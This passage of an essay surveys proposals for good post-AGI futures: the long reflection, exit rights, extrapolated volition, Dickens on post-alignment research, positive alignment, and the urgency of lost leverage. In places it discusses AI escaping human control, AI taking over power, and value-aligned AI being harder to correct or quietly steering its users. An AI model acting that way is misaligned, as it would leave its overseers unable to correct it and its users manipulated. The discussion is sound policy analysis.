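A competent dictatorship could have all five, but it would fail on MacAskill's second list, which is about how a society steers itself. On this list, people should keep a wide variety of futures possible, be able and willing to reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win over time. They should make decisions in ways that help them get what they value, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn. MacAskill calls the list provisional, and parts of it can conflict. An arrangement that nobody can overturn rules out some futures, and people who disagree about values will often disagree about which arguments are better.

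One reader of the essay objected that no "we" exists to do the steering. If people could have a productive discussion about where to go, the reader wrote, they would have had it already, so hoping for a consensus is itself utopian. This objection is fair against any plan that needs all of humanity to deliberate together, but weaker against particular steps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1967, yet both signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids countries to claim the Moon as territory. Still, a handful of companies and governments may end up doing the steering, rather than humanity as a whole, and they could call any outcome that suited them a viatopia.

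### The long reflection

The long reflection, which MacAskill has promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord, is one version of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe and then work out what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the reflection must take a long time, because superintelligent AI might help people finish it quickly.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* identifies a paradox in the plan. Making the world safe would very likely require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and the use of AI, but these are the decisions people are supposed to be reflecting on. Making some of them temporary would help. A 50-year ban on sending probes to other stars, for example, would be easier to undo than a rule about who owns the stars. That approach works less well for measures that have to bind everyone from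 the start, such as a world body that can stop any country from building a dangerous weapon.

It is also unclear who would declare the reflection over. A majority vote could end it too early, while requiring everyone to agree would let one stubborn group prolong it forever. Waiting also has drawbacks, particularly if people are losing influence to AI systems while they debate.

### Communities that people can leave

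Another way to avoid choosing one future is to allow many. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick described a "meta-utopia" in which communities pursue their own visions of a good society, nobody may impose theirs on anyone else, and people are free to leave. MacAskill once proposed something similar, expecting free choice to let the best societies win out over time. Other supporters don't rely on that prediction, because they think it is wrong for anyone, however wise, to impose a way of life on others.

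A right to leave a community does little unless somebody enforces it. A community with far stronger AI than its neighbours could close its borders, so some higher authority would have to be able to overrule it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that nobody could opt out of that authority. States already play this role, but they rarely have to restrain anyone vastly more capable than themselves. The authority would also have to distinguish between a community dominating its members and one just bringing up its children in its own faith.

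Digital minds make exit harder to guarantee. Someone could design minds that never want to leave, however bad their lives are. Preventing this would require controlling what kinds of minds anyone may create, which is a much greater power than guarding a border. Leaving would also be less useful if the nearest alternative was a star system so distant that it would change beyond recognition before a traveller arrived.

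Guaranteeing that people can always leave their communities means making at least one rule permanent. One compromise is to treat the rule like a constitution, which people can change only with broad agreement. That seems sensible, because people who can still move between communities have a better chance of recovering from a mistake than people who have all committed to one idea of the good life.

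### Letting AI work out what people would want

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would have AI do the reflecting. He meant it as a starting point, not a way to compute a final answer. The AI would act only where people's considered wishes strongly agreed, but it would need much less agreement to refuse to do something they would predictably regret. He also wanted safeguards, including a "Last Judge" who could veto the result.

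In a decentralised version, each person would have an AI that worked out their considered wishes and bargained with other people's AIs on their behalf. This avoids trusting one machine with everything, but it has no built-in way to correct mistakes that nearly everybody makes. If the slave owners of ancient Athens had each had such an AI, the bargaining might have made the slave market run better without ending slavery.

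Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* applies a complaint of Popper's to MacAskill's attempts to express value mathematically. Popper attacked thinkers who believed that a powerful enough intellectual method could answer questions about human affairs that the people involved would otherwise have to work out themselves. The complaint applies even more strongly to an AI that extrapolates everyone's wishes, because those people might not work out any of the answers themselves.

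*What Success Might Look Like* argues for keeping humans permanently in control instead. In its example, Alice runs a superintelligence company whose research she can't follow. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night finding ways to explain the decisions she has to make, and another company's AI systems check his work. She judges the results she can recognise, as a shopper can tell a phone is broken without knowing how to build one. If people later found a set of values good enough to make permanent, they could still adopt it.

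The scheme depends on people like Alice doing their jobs properly. If she stopped trying, the AI systems would manage without her for a long time, but if everyone in her position did the same, humans would eventually lose control. Her work would then be one of the few kinds that people still needed to do in a solved world.

### Getting there

Most of these proposals describe a stable arrangement but give little detail on how to reach it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* treats this as a general weakness of the literature. AI would already be powerful before the treaties and institutions for any of these arrangements were ready, and during that period a government or company could still win lasting control. People's actions in that period would largely determine which aims remained possible.

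The route people prefer depends partly on what they fear. Someone who expects terrorists to build plagues will accept more central control, while someone who fears dictators will want to spread power widely. It also depends on whether weapons favour attack or defence. If they favour attack, independent communities may not survive, and a single decent ruler may be the best anyone can hope for. So people who seem to disagree about which future to want may actually disagree about which side weapons will favour.

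Building better AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and negotiating would help on almost any route. These tools could help rivals reach deals and help communities with different values live side by side. A long reflection would need them almost by definition. But conspirators could use them too, so it matters who gets them first.

### Whether research can solve the problems in time

Advanced AI could bring large problems even if people solved alignment. The usual response to these post-alignment problems is to fund research on them. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) argues that this won't work if AI transforms the world within a decade. His list includes misuse, gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. He compares them to philosophical problems on which people have made little progress in 300 years. Getting even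 one of the post-alignment problems wrong could be catastrophic.

Suppose there are eight such problems, and researchers have an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each in time. Their chance of solving all eight is then only about 0.4 per cent. But the same calculation gives some support to direct research, because raising the chance of solving any one problem from 50 to 60 per cent makes solving all eight a fifth more likely.

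Dickens considers four alternatives. People could do meta-research on which approaches would help with all the problems at once, though he thinks this soon stops being useful because they have to pick a strategy eventually. They could pause work on the most advanced AI until they know how to solve the problems. They could build AI about as capable as humans and use it to work on the problems before building superintelligence. Or they could try to make superintelligence itself more likely to solve them.

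He prefers a pause, though he doubts it is achievable. He argues that the other problems need the extra time more than alignment does, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the others. Yet a pause might not help, because most people care little about wild animals or the welfare of AI systems. An aligned superintelligence might do better on such problems than humans would, even if nobody had directed it to solve them.

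Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so by default superintelligence would arrive before human-level AI could help with philosophy. Steering superintelligence is difficult because somebody has to grade its philosophy during training. Experts can tell that Kant's philosophy is better than an undergraduate's, but Dickens doubts they can tell whether it is better than Hume's, and he thinks the problems need better work than either produced. People would also have to act on the answers, and Dickens says factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers think it is wrong.

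Some readers thought Dickens underestimated AI. One replied that superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are, and that if humans could solve these problems, human-level AI could too. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where another reader argued that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve everything else. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" to mean either an AI that works out what is right and does it, or an AI that does what people want. He said almost everyone is trying to build the second kind, which leaves the other problems unsolved. He seems right, because an AI's skill at moral reasoning doesn't help if its owner never asks for its advice.

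Other replies raise stronger objections to Dickens's conclusion. One reader pointed out that many of the problems are about governance, so people can work on them without first settling old philosophical questions. A researcher who studies inequality and the concentration of power also wanted a global pause, but had no idea how to help bring one about and some idea how to reduce inequality. Dickens's argument is most convincing against research that is useful only after somebody has answered a deep question, and much less convincing against work on laws and institutions.

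### What people could do now

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) is largely about practical work of this kind. In it, MacAskill lists a wide range of proposals but warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or harmful.

Many of the proposed measures would keep options open. Governments could make coups harder by requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, and by buying military AI from several suppliers. Countries could agree to restrictions on the use of resources in space that take effect only once the space economy reaches, say, 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. These might be easier to pass than an immediate ban, because nobody would have to give up anything yet.

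MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements. After five years, its members began negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

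He thinks temporary rules are best for questions nobody yet knows enough to decide, such as what rights AI systems should have. He told 80,000 Hours that, even as a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. But an expiry date isn't enough by itself. The people who benefit from a law may be the ones who decide whether to renew it, and if they have become much more powerful in the meantime, others may be unable to stop them.

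Countries could also try to slow the intelligence explosion. Forethought's essay argues that leaders in both the United States and China would probably dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because it could threaten their positions. Each country could make a small pledge that would be hard to break secretly for long, such as limiting how many power stations it builds in a year, and watch whether the other did the same.

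Other proposals are about steering. MacAskill argues for more work on value-alignment, which he defines as building AI that wants to do good, alongside work on AI that lets people correct it and AI that can't do harm even if it tries. A politician's value-aligned AI adviser could push back against selfish plans, as an honest human adviser would. Such AI might also treat people decently if it escaped human control. But an AI with its own moral views may be harder to correct, and MacAskill accepts that there could be major trade-offs. Companies also have little reason to build AI that is open to revising its moral views, because they want its judgements to be predictable.

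He suggests that donors pay for AI systems to do philosophical and strategic research as soon as they are good enough. This would partly answer Dickens's worry about philosophy falling behind, if somebody could tell when the work was good.

Critics ask how anyone can know that such steps would help. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* accepts that events this century could have extremely lasting effects, but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that they would predictably change the future's expected value. A reader of *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, a short version of MacAskill's proposals, questions the priority he gives to preventing coups. The reader argues that someone who took over the world through technical foresight might have no worse values than the average person, and that AI persuasion could ruin public debate even if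 power stayed divided. The argument about dictators isn't very reassuring, since people might never be able to remove a bad dictator. But the reader is right that dividing power may not be enough to keep moral progress going.

### Training AI to support flourishing

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues propose that AI developers aim directly at flourishing, meaning people's lives going well. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define positive alignment as developing AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. They argue that users should be able to decide what flourishing means for them, and that many institutions should share oversight.

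Laukkonen and colleagues compare today's alignment research to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated more on illness than on what makes a life good. Current methods mostly push AI away from bad behaviour, such as helping people to build weapons. This leaves a wide range of behaviour that is harmless but does little for anyone's wellbeing, and developers have to deal with each new failure as it appears. They suggest that AI trained towards good behaviour might avoid many of these failures without a separate fix for each. For example, a harmless AI will write a student's essay if she asks, but an AI that knew she wanted to become a better writer might comment on her draft instead.

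This is a proposal for research, and nobody has yet shown that it works better than fixing failures one by one. The evidence cited for it includes studies in which methods from positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, but those studies were about people. Success would also be hard to measure, because common measures of flourishing include health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, and people disagree about how much each matters.

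An AI that pursued its own idea of the good life could also steer its users without their noticing. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to choose their own goals and authorise the AI to hold them to those goals, while others could choose an AI that simply follows instructions. This respects people's freedom but limits how much good the method can do. The people who would benefit most from pushback may choose the AI that only follows instructions, and companies may find that this kind of AI sells better.

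Positive alignment could partly address lost purpose, because AI that coaches people instead of taking over their tasks would help them keep their skills. It would do little about lost leverage, because a citizen with an excellent AI coach could still live under a government that ignored her.

### Three tests for what can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some work can wait for superintelligence. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. Waiting is a mistake when a problem arrives before AI can help, or when the best chance to deal with it comes early. This suggests three questions for deciding whether to work on a problem now: whether it could become irreversible before better help arrives, whether aligned AI would fix it later, and whether anyone can do anything useful about it today.

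| Problem | Irreversible before help arrives? | Would aligned AI fix it later? | Anything useful to do today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Very unlikely | Probably | Very little |
| Lost purpose | Unlikely | Partly, but it can't make people needed | Some, such as building AI that coaches people |
| Stagnation | Only if someone locks in rulers or values | Not if those in charge forbid change | Yes, such as passing laws that expire |
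| Value drift | Possibly, if people shut out other views | Partly, if people agree on what counts as drift | Some, such as setting norms against manipulation |
| Lost leverage | Yes | Not if it obeys the people who gained power | Yes, while ordinary people still have leverage |

Lost leverage is the most urgent of the five. Workers could lose the power to strike well before superintelligence exists. If a few people then took control of the later systems, nobody else could ask those systems to restore the balance of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a human power grab probably becomes possible before an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

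Some remedies also need an early start. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials often serve for years, however clever AI becomes. Deals to share power have to come before anyone has won, because until then a country would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything.

Stagnation is urgent only when it comes from lock-in. A society that has run out of discoveries may not need help, and one that has lost its skills can usually relearn them. But a ruling group that uses obedient AI to forbid change is much harder to deal with afterwards. The main precautions against this kind of stagnation are therefore the ones that protect people's leverage.

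The urgency of value drift is harder to judge. Drift would probably take many generations by ordinary means, which leaves time for people with better advice to notice it. Brain editing could make it much faster, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects technology for reshaping people's preferences to arrive late, and sees limited value in preparing for it now beyond having a few experts. Rules about how AI may influence its users are worth settling sooner, because people already ask AI for advice and the standards companies set for today's models could carry over to superintelligent advisers.

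The safety field can leave boredom for later, because bored people could try other things and get excellent advice on what to try. Most of the work on lost purpose can wait too, but people may start to lose practical reasons for effort long before a solved world arrives. AI could help them find new things to do, but it couldn't make other people depend on them. A society that wants to keep some work for humans might also find this easier before it gets used to machines doing everything.

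The three tests favour dangers with a clear point of no return. If nobody can tell when a slow loss will become irreversible, it may not seem urgent until it already is. Failing the first test is therefore a reason to give a problem less attention, but not to ignore it.

### How AI timelines change the answer

If superintelligence arrives within ten years, research that needs decades will come too late to guide the transition. People would then do better to focus on who will control AI and on getting good advice to decision-makers. If it takes 50 years, there is time for slower research and for public opinion to change, though detailed proposals written today are more likely to be out of date by then.

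Suppose a research project takes ten years to produce results and is worthless if an intelligence explosion starts first. If the chance of an explosion starting within ten years is one in three, the low end of MacAskill's estimate, the project loses a third of its expected value. Its results would have to be 1.5 times as valuable as a quick project's for the two to be equally worthwhile. That is a handicap, but not a reason to abandon slow research. If the chance were 90 per cent, the results would have to be ten times as valuable.

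The speed of the intelligence explosion matters as well as its date. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few months, better help would arrive soon after the danger, but governments might not be ready to use it. Getting useful AI advice even a few months earlier, or getting officials used to it beforehand, could then make a large difference. A slower explosion would prolong the dangerous period but give people more time to respond.

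Shorter timelines add much more urgency to some problems than to others. If superintelligence arrived next year, people could lose their political leverage within a few years. But nobody would face the boredom of a million-year life for a very long time, and by then people would have the superintelligence's advice.
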